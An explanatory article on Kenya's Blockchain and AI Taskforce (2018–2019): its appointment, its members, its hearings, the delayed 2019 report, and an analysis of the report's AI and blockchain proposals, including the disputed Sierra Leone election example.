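# Kenya's Distributed Ledgers and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce, 2018–2019

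## Why did Kenya set up the taskforce, and how did it work?

Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and Technology (ICT) appointed the Distributed Ledgers and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce, also called the Blockchain and AI Taskforce, in February 2018 to advise on new digital technologies. Its members were technologists, academics and business people. Its chairman was Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi academic who had once been the ministry's most senior civil servant. On 25 July 2019 Ndemo gave the taskforce's report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*, to Joe Mucheru, the Cabinet Secretary who headed the ministry. It was one of the first national reports on AI in Africa, although more of it was about blockchain.

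A distributed ledger is a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies. It has no central data store, a feature that GSMA's *Blockchain in Agriculture* (2025) highlights in its definition. A new entry is added only when the participating computers agree on it under a fixed set of rules called a consensus protocol. Blockchain is the best-known kind. It groups entries into blocks, and each block carries a short code calculated from the contents of the block before it. Altering an old entry changes that code, so the later blocks no longer match and the tampering is easy to detect.

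Taskforce member John Walubengo explained the appeal of distributed ledgers to general readers in Nation's *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*. A land registry, customs office or electoral commission holds the only authoritative copy of its records, and the public has to trust it not to abuse that control. Walubengo called this a single point of "trust" failure and argued that a shared ledger removes it by spreading control over many parties. He also gave a reason for studying AI and blockchain together. AI systems find patterns in large amounts of data and draw faulty conclusions from faulty data, so he argued that the data should be kept on a blockchain. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a blockchain protects records against later changes but doesn't correct errors made when they were entered.

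The other idea behind the taskforce's work was the Big Four Agenda, President Uhuru Kenyatta's second-term programme for food security, affordable housing, manufacturing and universal health coverage. Kenyatta wanted technology to serve all four priorities, and the ministry gave the taskforce the same purpose.

### From the president's call to the gazette notice

Kenyatta called for a taskforce in a speech at Strathmore University in Nairobi, at an event held in partnership with Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. According to CIO Africa's *Kenya to commission a taskforce on Blockchain and IoT*, he wanted it to cover blockchain and the internet of things, meaning sensors and everyday devices that exchange data online. He did not ask for it to cover AI. He spoke of better weather and crop information for farmers, the tracking of counterfeit farm inputs, and easier access to health services.

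Mucheru unveiled the taskforce a day later, with AI in its remit. The speed surprised reporters used to a slower government, but the ministry had been preparing for some time. Mucheru had affirmed the plan in January, and ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to set up blockchain taskforce* reports that people were already applying to take part. On 17 January a subscriber to the mailing list of KICTANet, a network of people and organisations interested in Kenyan ICT policy, had shared a news link about a blockchain and AI taskforce. Rad! (2018) replied in *Government going for blockchain technology*, asking how one could join. AI was therefore part of the plan about six weeks before the president spoke, and his speech publicly backed work the ministry had already begun.

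The taskforce's formal appointment is dated 28 February 2018. Digital Policy Alert's entry, *Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communication, and Technology establishes the Distributed Ledgers Technologies*, identifies it as Gazette Notice No. 2095, and Walubengo dated that issue of the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal, to 9 March. In the notice, as quoted by the Kenyan radio station Baraka FM, Mucheru asked the taskforce to explore distributed ledgers ("blockchain and hashgraph"), artificial intelligence, 5G wireless networks and the internet of things. Hashgraph is a distributed ledger that doesn't use a single chain of blocks. Mucheru described all of these as technologies that "demonstrate great potential to transform Kenya's economy", so the taskforce started with a list of technologies and had to look for uses for them.

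Mucheru described the product he wanted as a roadmap for fifteen years, with job creation as the main goal. A news report of 28 February, which survives as Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial intelligence*, lists the areas it was to cover: financial inclusion, cybersecurity, land titling, elections, a single digital identity and public services in general. Because a year in ICT was like five elsewhere, Mucheru said, he had divided the period into five-year stages. The later milestones were 2027 and 2032, which puts the end of the first stage in 2022. (Citizen Digital's *Govt sets up blockchain taskforce* has him speaking of four-year blocks, which do not fit those dates.)

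News reports differ on what the taskforce had to deliver within three months. Citizen Digital reported that it would review the advantages and drawbacks of blockchain, work out how government services could use it, and write an implementation strategy with performance indicators and delivery dates. Baraka FM, working from the notice, mentioned only a progress report. If Citizen Digital was right, the taskforce missed its deadline at the end of May 2018 by more than a year, but if only a progress report was due, it may have met its formal duty and taken a long time over the rest.

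The ministers and the chairman explained the taskforce mostly in terms of Kenya's standing. Mucheru wanted the country to come up first when people searched online for terms such as "entrepreneurship" and "venture capital funds", and he hoped for a domestic semiconductor and electronics industry. Ndemo described the underlying worry at a Nairobi conference later in 2018. "If we don't understand it we will depend on others for innovation," he said, according to ITWeb Africa's *Lack of legislation won't curb Kenya's blockchain enthusiasm*.

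The Central Bank of Kenya and the Capital Markets Authority, which regulates securities, were more cautious, and both had warned the public about cryptocurrencies. Mucheru replied that neither had called them illegal, and that Kenya did not need to be first but should avoid being last. The taskforce's list also included elections, although there was little public confidence in the government's use of technology. The researcher Nyabola (2021) recalls in *Old Cracks, New Tech* that the announcement came soon after the "deeply flawed digital election of 2017" and met with considerable disbelief, because the same administration had not shown that it could make technology work in politics.

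### The chairman and the members

Ndemo was an obvious choice because he had worked on large public technology projects as Permanent Secretary, the top civil servant, in the information ministry under President Mwai Kibaki. He worked to connect East Africa to the rest of the world by undersea fibre-optic cable, promoted the outsourcing industry and helped to launch Konza City, a planned technology hub. CIO Africa's *Who made the cut to new 11 person Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* credits him with a large part in Kenya's reputation as the "Silicon Savannah". He held a doctorate in industrial economics from Sheffield, and had been a financial systems analyst at the American medical device company Medtronic before joining the University of Nairobi in 1993.

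CIO Africa also profiled most of the other members named in February 2018:

| Background | Member | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Stephen Chege | Director of corporate affairs, Safaricom |
| IBM Research Africa | Charity Wayua | Research manager, public sector team |
| IBM Research Africa | Elizabeth Ondula | Research software engineer |
| Universities | John Walubengo | Dean of computing and IT, Multimedia University |
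| Finance | Fred Michuki | Managing director, Mobile Financial Solutions |
| Start-ups and investment | Juliana Rotich | Venture partner; co-founder of the crowdsourcing platform Ushahidi |
| Start-ups and investment | Lesley Mbogo | Head of mobile apps, M-KOPA Solar |
| Government | Michael Onyango | Former ICT minister of Kisumu County |

The remaining two were John Gitau and Mahmoud Mohamed Noor, for whom CIO Africa had no biographies. Its writer noticed that nearly everyone on the list had worked with government in some way. Wayua's team, for example, was advising the state on reforms to make doing business easier.

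The members understood payments, software and regulation, but had less expertise in AI. Among the profiles, only Ondula's mentions machine learning, and her research at IBM was on using blockchain to secure connected devices. None of the profiled members came from medicine, farming, housing or land administration, although the taskforce had to propose uses in each of those fields. Nor did any come from the electoral commission, the central bank or a group working on privacy or consumer rights. Rotich, a digital activist and entrepreneur, was the closest to a civil society representative. Safaricom, which runs Kenya's dominant mobile money service, M-Pesa, had two connections to the taskforce, whose remit included digital payments. Chege managed the company's dealings with regulators, and The Conversation's *Bitange Ndemo*, a profile from Ndemo's time as chairman, lists him as an adviser and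 board member to organisations including Safaricom.

Accounts of the taskforce put its size at 10, 11 or 14. The first two figures differ only in whether they include the chairman, Ndemo. The report that Abacus reposted describes a "10-member" taskforce under Ndemo and names ten people besides him, while Kenyans.co.ke's *Bitange Ndemo Selected to Lead Blockchain Taskforce* lists the same ten and counts him as the eleventh. (Citizen Digital lists an extra "Steven Rotich", probably a slip that merged Stephen Chege with Juliana Rotich.) The figure of 14 comes from the ministry's account of the handover at the end of the taskforce's work, in which Korir (2019) named 13 members in addition to Ndemo. Ten of them match the names from 2018, if "Lesley Chege" is the person earlier lists call Lesley Mbogo. The other three are Sachin Kamath, Daniel Obam and Martin Murungi. Korir did not say when they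 joined or what they contributed, and the press still reported 11 members in November 2018.

### Hearings, delay and handover

The taskforce gathered its evidence mainly by inviting people to present. It asked for written memoranda and proposals for presentations by 13 April 2018. The notice in BitcoinKE's *Kenya Blockchain Taskforce Memoranda / Presentations close on 13th April 2018* was for third parties who wanted to contribute and hoped to work with the taskforce on putting ideas into practice. A schedule from Kenya's Ministry of ICT has about 60 entries for three days of hearings, 17 to 19 April, first at the ministry's building and then at the Nairobi offices of the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Most entries are names of individuals. Oracle and Huawei each had a slot, and a few presenters spoke by video link.

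Onyango later gave larger totals of about 150 presentations and about 90 people who came to see the taskforce, some from abroad (Kondo, 2018, *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*). The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless some people presented more than once or sent material without appearing. If 90 is right, the hearings must have continued after April, as the ministry had said they would.

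An open call is a quick way to learn what firms and enthusiasts have to offer, but a poor way to find out whether their products work, because the people who answer tend to have something to sell or a cause to promote. When Mucheru received the 2019 report, he acknowledged that "these are recommendations that have come from the industry" (Techweez, 2019). At least one idea also seems to have come before the evidence. *Connected Kenya 2018 Summit to Precede Blockchain Taskforce's Technology Report* (Techweez, 2018) reported that the group had suggested a local cryptocurrency at the outset of its study.

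The taskforce also looked into whether Kenya would need to change its laws and regulations to accommodate blockchain services, according to Jerome Ochieng', by then the ministry's top civil servant. During the work, Ndemo thought that no area had a full legal framework and that going ahead without one would cause problems. A system for verifying university certificates on a blockchain, for instance, would need digital tokens, which Kenyan legislation did not fully cover. He suggested letting innovators test their products in a sandbox, a supervised trial with limited risk, until the legal framework was in place.

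According to Ochieng', the taskforce had completed its findings by early October 2018. Techweez expected the report before the end of that month, around the time of a government technology summit, but it did not appear. On 21 November, Kondo reported that Onyango had said that the report was 192 pages long and that the taskforce had asked Mucheru for an appointment to hand it over, so that he could release it to the public.

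The public was still waiting for the report in April 2019, when the consultant Hussein (2019), in *Blockchain Taskforce Report*, asked Ndemo on the KICTANet list for an update and wondered whether it should have been out months before. A man of the same name is on the schedule of presenters for 18 April 2018, so he may have been asking what had happened to his own evidence. Another subscriber, Mwendwa Kivuva, listed the report among six official documents that people were waiting for, including the data protection bill and an ICT policy in draft since 2016. Subscribers then discussed a recent meeting between the ministry and KEPSA, the Kenya Private Sector Alliance. When one suggested that KEPSA had represented all stakeholders, Hussein replied that it was a business grouping and should not be confused with the Kenyan people. None of them knew what the meeting had been about, so the exchange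 is better evidence that subscribers were irritated by how the ministry consulted than that the taskforce's findings were discussed privately.

The taskforce handed over its report at Teleposta Towers in Nairobi on 25 July 2019, nearly 17 months after it was appointed, and the ministry put the report online for anyone to download. Onyango had said about eight months earlier that the taskforce was ready to deliver, so slow drafting is unlikely to explain the whole delay. Neither Ndemo nor Mucheru gave a reason in the press coverage of the handover, and it is not known whether the taskforce kept revising the text or the ministry was slow to receive it.

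The document had also become shorter. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* and Nyabola both give its length as 123 pages, 69 fewer than Onyango had announced in November. Cuts, a new layout or the removal of appendices could each explain the difference, but no one involved has said publicly which it was.

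## What did the 2019 report say about AI, and how early was it in Africa?

The taskforce was less precise about AI than about blockchain. It expected AI to help the government analyse data, make decisions more efficiently and predict events. Nyabola, who discusses the proposals in a paper for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, concluded that the Kenyan government saw far more use for distributed ledgers than for AI in improving how it ran the country. The report's AI material also seems to have been short. The page references for AI's uses and risks in Kenya, both in Nyabola's paper and in Akello's *Artificial Intelligence in Kenya* (2022), a policy brief for the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, all fall between pages 39 and 46.

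### What AI would do

Many of the recommendations referred to "blockchain and AI" together, but only the AI would draw conclusions from the data, such as which payment looks suspicious or which crop is likely to fail. The published accounts describe the taskforce's aims for AI but give few design details. To judge the proposals, it helps to consider what data each system would need and who would act on its results.

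According to Business Daily, the taskforce wanted Kenya to use AI and analytics to detect food fraud and trace unsafe products. It also wanted a public service for tracking where food came from and reporting unsafe items. A fraud detector would need delivery records, laboratory results and consumer complaints. It might flag a dairy that was selling more milk than its suppliers could produce, and an inspector would then visit. Tracing a carton of milk back to the farm is simpler and doesn't require AI. It needs a complete record of sales, which a blockchain or an ordinary database can hold. Mucheru blurred the two tasks when he received the report. *Kenya to use blockchain to boost food security* (Njoroge, 2019) reports that he told journalists AI could track produce from seed to market. The summary in South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain* assigns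 that job to blockchain.

Training farmers to improve the quality of their produce suits AI better. A system could use a farmer's location, crop and questions, along with soil and weather data, to send advice by phone, and the farmer would decide whether to follow it. Akello describes one such service in Kenya, Arifu, whose chatbot advises farmers on matters such as which fertiliser suits their soil. The taskforce also suggested using AI to predict droughts and pest attacks from large sets of weather data.

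The report's two main Kenyan examples were start-ups. Twiga Foods, which moves farm produce to market, used AI alongside blockchain to track goods and build up credit information on its customers, so it could lend to small and medium-sized buyers who would not otherwise have qualified. M-Shule sent lessons to pupils' phones, assessed their answers continuously and adjusted the next lesson to match. Ndemo argued for such teaching at the handover, saying that AI could improve results through "personalised virtual lessons" (quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Kenya to deploy AI and blockchain to weed out corruption*, 2019). Nyabola thought that the choice of home-grown firms strengthened the argument that Kenya was almost ready for AI and needed only helpful policy. But the two examples were thin support for a national programme, because Nyabola also found that Twiga's use of AI was at an early stage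 and poorly documented, and M-Shule's 2018 pilot had covered 15 schools.

In health, the taskforce hoped to reduce misdiagnosis, shorten triage (the sorting of patients by urgency) and bring specialists closer to patients. A diagnostic system compares a patient's symptoms, test results or scans with earlier cases and suggests a condition, which a clinician then confirms or rejects. Nyabola describes a project with the University of Helsinki at Kenya's Kinondo Health Centre, where AI examined cervical smears for abnormal cells. Holmström and colleagues reported early results showing that such a system could come close to the accuracy of highly trained experts. This is good evidence for one screening task at a clinic short of pathologists, but it doesn't show that AI would reduce misdiagnosis in general. The taskforce also proposed using blockchain to protect medical records, manage patients'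 consent and trace medicines.

Predictions about people can also go out of date. Balzer and colleagues found that machine learning was better at identifying people at high risk of HIV in rural Kenya and Uganda. Nyabola objected that a category such as "young woman" describes who is at risk now, while other groups faced more risk in the past. A clinic that kept using an old model could send prevention services to the wrong people.

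The taskforce's proposals on financial fraud were its most coherent. It recommended using blockchain and AI to identify signs of fraud, passing a law to make financial institutions report fraud incidents, and having the central bank check those reports with the same technologies. A fraud model learns from past transactions that investigators have marked as honest or fraudulent, so a reporting law would supply the examples. The model would then score new payments by features such as the amount, the time and the accounts involved, and bank staff would decide which to stop. The central bank could use a similar system to spot an institution that reported unusually few cases. Blockchain's only role would be to prevent institutions from quietly changing a report after filing it. The main drawback would be false alarms, because honest customers could lose access to their money while staff investigated.

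The taskforce's main argument for both technologies was that they could fight corruption, but this was its weakest argument for AI. In the passage that Business Daily quotes, it reasoned that blockchain and AI offer "transparency and immutability". Korir (2019) gave the same reason in the ministry's account of the handover, and *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), an academic survey, repeated it. Immutability (resistance to tampering) is a property of blockchains, not of AI systems, many of which are hard even for experts to inspect.

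Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war* lists Ghana, Georgia and Ukraine as countries using blockchain and AI against corruption, but it describes only land titles on a blockchain. Ogundeji (2019), in *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens*, explains that the taskforce expected blockchain to reduce the number of middlemen, limit officials' discretion, and give police and auditors a permanent record of transactions. AI could help auditors read that record. Given data on tenders, payments and company ownership, it might flag rival bidders with the same directors or prices far above the market rate. An auditor would still have to investigate, and would need the independence to pursue a powerful suspect.

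The taskforce also suggested uses for AI in the other Big Four priorities. In factories, AI could use machine data to predict equipment failures, so that engineers could make repairs early and waste less material. In housing, it could help to value property and improve search tools for landlords, tenants and buyers. But Kenyatta's priority was affordable housing, and better search tools would not increase the supply of homes.

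### Investment, skills and regulation

The taskforce wanted the government to extend the domestic fibre-optic network, educate the public widely about the new technologies, and fund development through partnerships with private companies. The gaps it identified persisted. In January 2022 Akello reported that 37% of Kenyans were connected to the internet and that only one in four university graduates had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Akello also found no government-funded AI research projects in the country. Akello attributed the connectivity gap partly to the price of data and devices and to poor digital skills, so more fibre would have solved only part of the problem.

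The taskforce also proposed a national "brain trust". According to Nyabola, it would help the ministry anticipate AI developments abroad and prepare for their effects in Kenya. ITWeb Africa reported that it would manage all the emerging technologies. This second role is much larger and would need staff and legal powers.

The taskforce argued that effective regulation would balance protecting citizens with private sector innovation, according to South Africa Today. The right balance depends on the use. Light rules for AI credit scoring would let new lenders compete with banks, but borrowers would need a way to challenge a wrong score. If many lenders relied on the same faulty model, their losses could also threaten financial stability. To keep markets honest, fraud detection needs to catch offenders without blocking legitimate trade. A wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, so a medical system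 needs stronger proof that it works before doctors rely on it.

The taskforce's most concrete legal tool, a regulatory sandbox, favoured innovation. Nyabola reports that it would suspend existing laws that might prohibit some AI activities. A supervised trial can be a sensible way to learn what rules a technology needs, but some of the laws that restrict developers exist to protect patients, borrowers or voters. A sandbox is safe only if the regulator decides in advance which of these laws still apply. Nyabola saw the overall approach as a call for a "permissive regulatory environment", while South Africa Today's headline described it as a call for regulation. Both descriptions have some basis, since Akello reports that the taskforce wanted policies that would promote AI and protect human rights.

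### The risks it named and the questions it left open

Nyabola lists four dangers of AI that the taskforce named: mass unemployment, especially in the civil service; loss of privacy as the state gained more power to watch people and collect data; unethical systems that encode bias or learn from bad data; and the use of AI as a weapon, in cyberattacks or drones. Akello adds that the taskforce linked a lack of regulation to risks for privacy, jobs and human rights, and recommended analysing AI's risks and putting safeguards in place.

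The report's best argument was about bias. Because there was little Kenyan data for training AI, many available systems had been trained on data from countries unlike Kenya, and the taskforce warned that they could produce poor or dangerous results. It recommended local research as the remedy. Local data would help with crops or languages, but it can also reflect local discrimination. Nyabola points out that Kenya's identity system was already biased against minority groups, so a model trained on its records could reproduce that bias.

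The taskforce contradicted itself on privacy. It warned about state surveillance, yet it proposed that the government be the main collector of data and named profitability as a desirable result of using AI. Nyabola found that the taskforce's plans for deploying AI did not take account of privacy and personal autonomy, and noted that the taskforce wrote before Kenya passed the Data Protection Act of 2019. Surveillance was already a practical concern in Nairobi, where Akello describes a network of 1,800 high-definition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei, which had also presented to the taskforce. Fairness was also a concern because, according to Nyabola, some of the health technologies that the taskforce praised came from university groups that later set up companies to profit from them, although Kenyans had provided the data for free.

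The job losses were awkward for a taskforce that Mucheru had set up mainly to create jobs. Neither Nyabola nor Akello describes a plan for the civil servants whose work AI might take over. Neither mentions rules on who would be liable for a wrong decision, how a person could appeal, or what tests a system should pass before public use. The advice to analyse and reduce risks is sound, but it leaves those decisions to whoever writes the rules later.

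Nyabola usefully separates the proposals by whether they affect people's political or social rights. AI that predicts a machine failure or moves vegetables to market usually doesn't, and can simply make a process work better. Nyabola wanted room for people to intervene when AI is used in policing, surveillance or public services, where those rights are affected. The taskforce's vague definition of AI made such distinctions harder to draw. Tech Policy Press' *Kenya must update its regulatory frameworks to keep pace with AI* is more favourable, and credits the taskforce with a strategic course towards a roadmap for upholding human rights. That fairly describes the taskforce's aims, but Nyabola, who read the report more closely, found few measures to achieve them.

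### Was it early?

Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017, and Mauritius published Africa's first in 2018. If Kenya's ministry had released the taskforce's findings in November 2018, when Onyango said they were ready, Kenya would have published in the same year as Mauritius. The taskforce did not see Kenya as a pioneer. According to Nyabola, it used examples from Mauritius, South Africa and Tunisia to argue that Kenya's position was at risk if it moved too slowly.

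The 2019 report came before Egypt's AI strategy and Rwanda's AI policy, though sources disagree on when each was published. *Empowering Africa* (2024), a survey of AI adoption, dates Egypt's strategy to July 2021, while the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* gives 2020. The OECD dates Rwanda's policy to 2022, while the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Nairobi's Strathmore University, cites it as a 2023 document.

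| Country | Date | Status | Funding, timetable and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | National strategy | No dedicated funding or firm implementation plan |
| Kenya | July 2019 | Advice to the ICT ministry | No AI budget or measurable AI targets in the published accounts |
| Egypt | 2020 or 2021 | National strategy | Three to five years to carry it out |
| Rwanda | 2022 or 2023 | National policy | 14 recommendations; separate indicators for six priority areas |

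None of these documents was a law. But a government that adopts a strategy or policy commits itself to a plan the public can hold it to, while an advisory report commits only the people who wrote it. Mucheru said in July 2019 that the government would fully support the recommendations, and that Kenyans would be able to comment before the document went to parliament for discussion. In January 2022, Akello found that Kenya still had neither an AI strategy nor a law on AI.

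Rwanda's later AI policy called for ethical and safety precautions so that AI would benefit citizens without harming them, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). Kenya's taskforce had wanted much the same, but Rwanda also set up a Responsible AI Office under its policy and published a framework for measuring progress.

Counts of national AI strategies generally left Kenya out. Stanford University's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* listed the taskforce under "Others" and cited only a news article, although the 2019 report had been online for well over a year. In February 2022, TechCabal's *Are African governments ready for Artificial Intelligence?* counted Mauritius and Egypt as the only African countries with an official strategy. It said the taskforce was still expected to provide Kenya's roadmap, which Ndemo had delivered two and a half years earlier.

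The same pattern continued in 2024. CIPIT's *Informed Approach to the Design and Formulation of Artificial Intelligence National Strategy* (2024) studied five African strategies, none of them Kenya's. *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024), a survey of language technology, said the country had neither an AI strategy nor AI regulation. One exception is *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024), which describes a taskforce whose explicit goal was to write a national AI strategy and refers to its "2022 AI strategy report". But the date is wrong, and Mucheru had asked for a roadmap covering several technologies. The OECD lists Kenya as adopting an AI strategy only in 2025.

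Mauritius's document resembled Kenya's more than its title suggests. According to *Mauritius AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, it also began as the report of a working group. The group met seven times in a month under a steering committee chaired by the Secretary to the Cabinet. Like Kenya's, the document covered blockchain, for use in tax payments, land registration and health insurance. The Commonwealth notes that it recommended a permanent ethics committee and a special group to amend the data protection law. These safeguards are more specific than those Nyabola and Akello found in Kenya's report.

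Official status did not ensure that Mauritius carried out its plan. A second entry in the OECD database, *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), records that the strategy had no clear accountability mechanism and that its proposed AI council was never fully established. A broader technology council followed in 2022 but did not focus on the strategy's recommendations. L'Express, a Mauritian newspaper, reports that the government set aside 25 million rupees (roughly half a million US dollars) for AI in the public sector in its 2025–2026 budget, seven years after the strategy appeared. Mauritius launched a new national AI strategy in 2026 with support from the United Nations Development Programme.

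## What did the report propose for blockchain, and did those proposals hold up?

Many of the blockchain proposals depended on each other. The taskforce wanted the central bank to issue digital money, the state to give every citizen a trusted digital identity, and public offices to keep their records on shared ledgers. For example, a farmer would use the identity to collect a fertiliser subsidy as a digital token. If the identity scheme failed, much of the rest would be delayed.

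### Digital money, coins and payments

A digital fiat currency is state money in digital form. The balance in an M-Pesa account is backed by deposits at commercial banks, whereas a digital shilling would be a direct claim on the central bank, like a banknote. The taskforce described its version in a shortened report in mid-2018. According to Citizen Digital's *Blockchain taskforce mulls regulated digital currency*, the currency would have a fixed face value and be legal tender for all public and private payments. Ndemo valued its traceability because a record of who paid whom would help expose bribes. The state could also use that record to see what ordinary people bought, especially as the taskforce wanted to link the currency to each person's digital identity.

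Members of the taskforce described the currency differently. Ndemo spoke of money that the public would use instead of cash. Walubengo, in Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*, described tokens that the central bank would exchange with retail banks, which would change how banks settle debts to each other but make little difference to their customers. TechMoran's *Kenya's Blockchain Taskforce recommending the creation of a local cryptocurrency* (2018) reported that the currency would enter the market through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which a firm or government raises money by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. An ICO is an odd way to launch a currency, because people usually buy such tokens hoping the price will rise, and the price of a digital shilling would be fixed.

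The taskforce also wanted to use ICOs to raise money. Small firms would join a digital asset registry, where investors could view a portfolio of their websites, videos and logos. The government would issue what the taskforce called an "infrastructure coin", or a coin aimed at unemployment, and so borrow less from abroad. The Standard adds that the state would have a trading platform for the offerings.

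The taskforce's claim that coins would reduce the national debt doesn't hold up well. If the government sold coins to build a road and promised to buy them back, it would be borrowing the money. If the coins paid for future journeys, it would be selling its toll income in advance and would have less to spend later. If they carried neither right, buyers could only hope to resell them. Raising money at home in shillings would reduce exchange-rate risk, but so would an ordinary bond. Kenya had been selling small infrastructure bonds by mobile phone, under the name M-Akiba, since 2017.

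The national payment gateway was a more practical idea. The taskforce took India as its example and proposed a public-private partnership to run a central point through which banks, cash machines and mobile money services would exchange payments. Connecting 20 providers directly to one another takes 190 links, while connecting them through a gateway takes 20. A gateway could lower the cost of transactions, but it doesn't require a blockchain. It would also create a powerful central operator, although Walubengo's case for blockchain was that no single body should control a vital record.

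The taskforce recommended supervised trials of new financial products in a regulatory sandbox. For example, a lender might serve a few hundred customers, with a cap on each loan, while the regulator watched for losses and complaints. The idea was already familiar in Kenya. BitcoinKE, a cryptocurrency news site, lists the Capital Markets Authority's sandbox among the examples and contributors that the 2019 report highlighted.

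### Identity, subsidies, medicines and land

The taskforce wanted blockchain to provide "a single source of truth" for all government documents and services, supported by the digital currency and Huduma Namba, a government scheme to register every resident's personal details under a single number. Each citizen would also have a digital locker for papers such as birth certificates and credit reports. Ndemo gave the example of Umoja, a Nairobi housing estate. He said the state had built it for poor people, but rich people ended up buying the houses and renting them back to the poor. A trusted identity could prove who was allocated a house, but not who later lived there or collected the rent.

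The taskforce proposed paying farm subsidies as a blockchain-controlled "Agri-token". It left the details open, but such a system would normally credit tokens to a farmer's identity, let the farmer spend them on fertiliser at approved shops, and pay each shop for the tokens it returned. This would stop shops from claiming for bags that no farmer had ordered. But the system would still pay out for invented farmers on the official list, and real farmers could still swap tokens for cash with dishonest shopkeepers.

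Medicine tracing has a similar limit. The manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy would each record a pack's code as it passed through their hands, and the customer would check the history before taking the drug. If a counterfeiter copied a genuine code, the system could notice the same pack turning up in two towns. It couldn't tell which pack was real, or whether someone had refilled a genuine box. (The taskforce also suggested a "health token" to reward people for living healthily.)

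The taskforce wanted to start by automating all land records nationwide. The government would then amend the Land Registration Act and the Community Land Act and write guidelines for electronic titles. Ndemo expected a blockchain registry to reduce corruption in land registration and make it easier for people to prove ownership and get credit.

### Would permanent records stop corruption?

Land is a good test of the taskforce's main argument, because the value of a registry depends on who can put false information into it. Suppose Achieng owns a plot and the ledger correctly lists her as the owner. A land officer takes a bribe, accepts a forged transfer form and signs an entry that gives the plot to a speculator. The computers that share the ledger check that the plot exists, that Achieng is its latest owner and that the officer's digital signature is valid. All three checks pass, so they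 accept the entry. The ledger then preserves the false title in many matching copies, and a bank may lend against it.

The ledger still helps Achieng. Her earlier title remains in the history, and the new entry shows whose credentials were used to approve the transfer and when. If the officer later tries to backdate or delete the transfer, the copies will no longer match. The speculator also can't sell the plot to two buyers on the ledger, because the rules would block the second sale. But none of these features reveals the original forgery, so someone still has to notice it.

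Walubengo answered that a blockchain can also control what enters a record, because systems run by several institutions have to accept each entry. This does protect against an ICT director or technician who changes the database alone, but it stops a bribed officer only if the other institutions check something the officer can't forge. The registry could require Achieng's digital signature, alert her by phone and wait two weeks before completing the transfer. A second office could interview both parties, and a surveyor could visit the plot. Courts would also need the power to order a new entry returning the land to her. Most of these checks would work with an ordinary database too.

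The taskforce's plan to start by automating the paper files adds another danger, because any forged titles already in those files would be among the new ledger's first records and look more trustworthy than before. Resolving old disputes is slow and expensive, but it has to happen before the records become permanent.

Ndemo made a similar argument about IFMIS, the government's financial management system. "We shouldn't be asking questions after the money has left," he said, according to TokenPost, and he thought blockchain would let people see spending as it happened. That would help an auditor who had the power to stop a payment, but an inflated invoice with all the right signatures would still look valid.

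### Counting votes, and the Sierra Leone example

The taskforce planned to introduce blockchain voting gradually. In the short term, schools, professional associations, savings cooperatives and other institutions would use it for their own elections. The electoral commission would then try it in county assembly elections and, once people trusted it, in tallying the presidential vote. Mucheru wanted to move faster. When he received the report, he welcomed the idea that transmission of the next election's results should be "fully digitized and done through Blockchain".

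Kenya's electronic transmission system sends results from polling stations to be added up centrally. If parties and observers held copies of those results on a shared ledger, nobody could secretly change a station's figure on the way. The ledger would not show whether officials had counted the ballots honestly. It also would not have fixed the failures of 2013, when identification kits lacked power and the transmission system was overloaded, according to New America's *Sierra Leone Did Not Hold the World's First 'Blockchain Election'* (2018).

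The taskforce cited Sierra Leone as evidence that the idea could work. In the passage that Business Daily quotes, it wrote that the country had become the first in the world to use blockchain in tallying a presidential election, "alongside the normal process". Sierra Leone's electoral commission had denied this 16 months before the taskforce handed over its report. Its chairman, Mohamed Conteh, said on 18 March 2018 that the commission "is not using blockchain technology in any part of the electoral process", as quoted by The Next Web. The next day the commission explained that it tallied results in its own conventional database, first developed for the 2012 elections.

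The story came from Agora, a Swiss blockchain company that the commission had accredited as an observer. According to Quartz, Agora's staff typed in results announced by local polling agents at 280 polling centres in the west of the country. The Next Web reported 250 polling stations, about 2% of the national total. Zambrano, Young and Verhulst (2018) explain in *Seeking Ways to Prevent Electoral Fraud using Blockchain in Sierra Leone* that Agora calculated short codes from batches of this data and stored them on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Anyone could later recalculate the codes to see whether the data had changed.

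Sources disagree about how accurate Agora's count was. Zambrano and colleagues, relying on the company, report that it gave the All People's Congress 54.71% of the vote in the area, against an official 54.74%, although Agora had counted 525,547 fewer votes. The Next Web cites an analysis by the French broadcaster RFI that found considerable differences from the official results in the two districts. The count's accuracy depended on people copying numbers correctly, because the blockchain could only protect what they had typed. The taskforce acknowledged the separate official count with the phrase "alongside the normal process", but it credited the country with an experiment that a private observer had run, so the case was not the precedent for Kenya that it seemed to be.

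### What practitioners made of it

In August 2019 blockchain practitioners met in Nairobi to critique the report, in a discussion led by Roselyn Gicira, chair of the Blockchain Association of Kenya. Nation's *Go for blockchain and AI, forum urges Kenyan firms* reports that the participants saw more opportunities than challenges, and most of the ideas it describes would have extended the taskforce's plans. Cyril Michino wanted a shared ledger to manage stock from factories to shops. Pablo Muigai, a developer, had seen a meat exporter lose a million shillings because poor handwriting led to spelling errors in airport documents. The forum also recommended a blockchain register of shipping containers and school lessons on the technologies.

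Shared digital records suit some of these problems, but others need a trusted person on site. Johnson Gitonga, a writer and blockchain enthusiast, knew a man who had lost six containers of avocados because the importer called them rejects and nobody could give a verifiable second opinion. A ledger could preserve an inspector's verdict, but someone would still have to inspect the fruit. Amos Kinuthia proposed putting all Huduma Namba data on a government blockchain. This would have made personal information harder to correct or delete, and the Data Protection Act passed that November gave people the right to request both.

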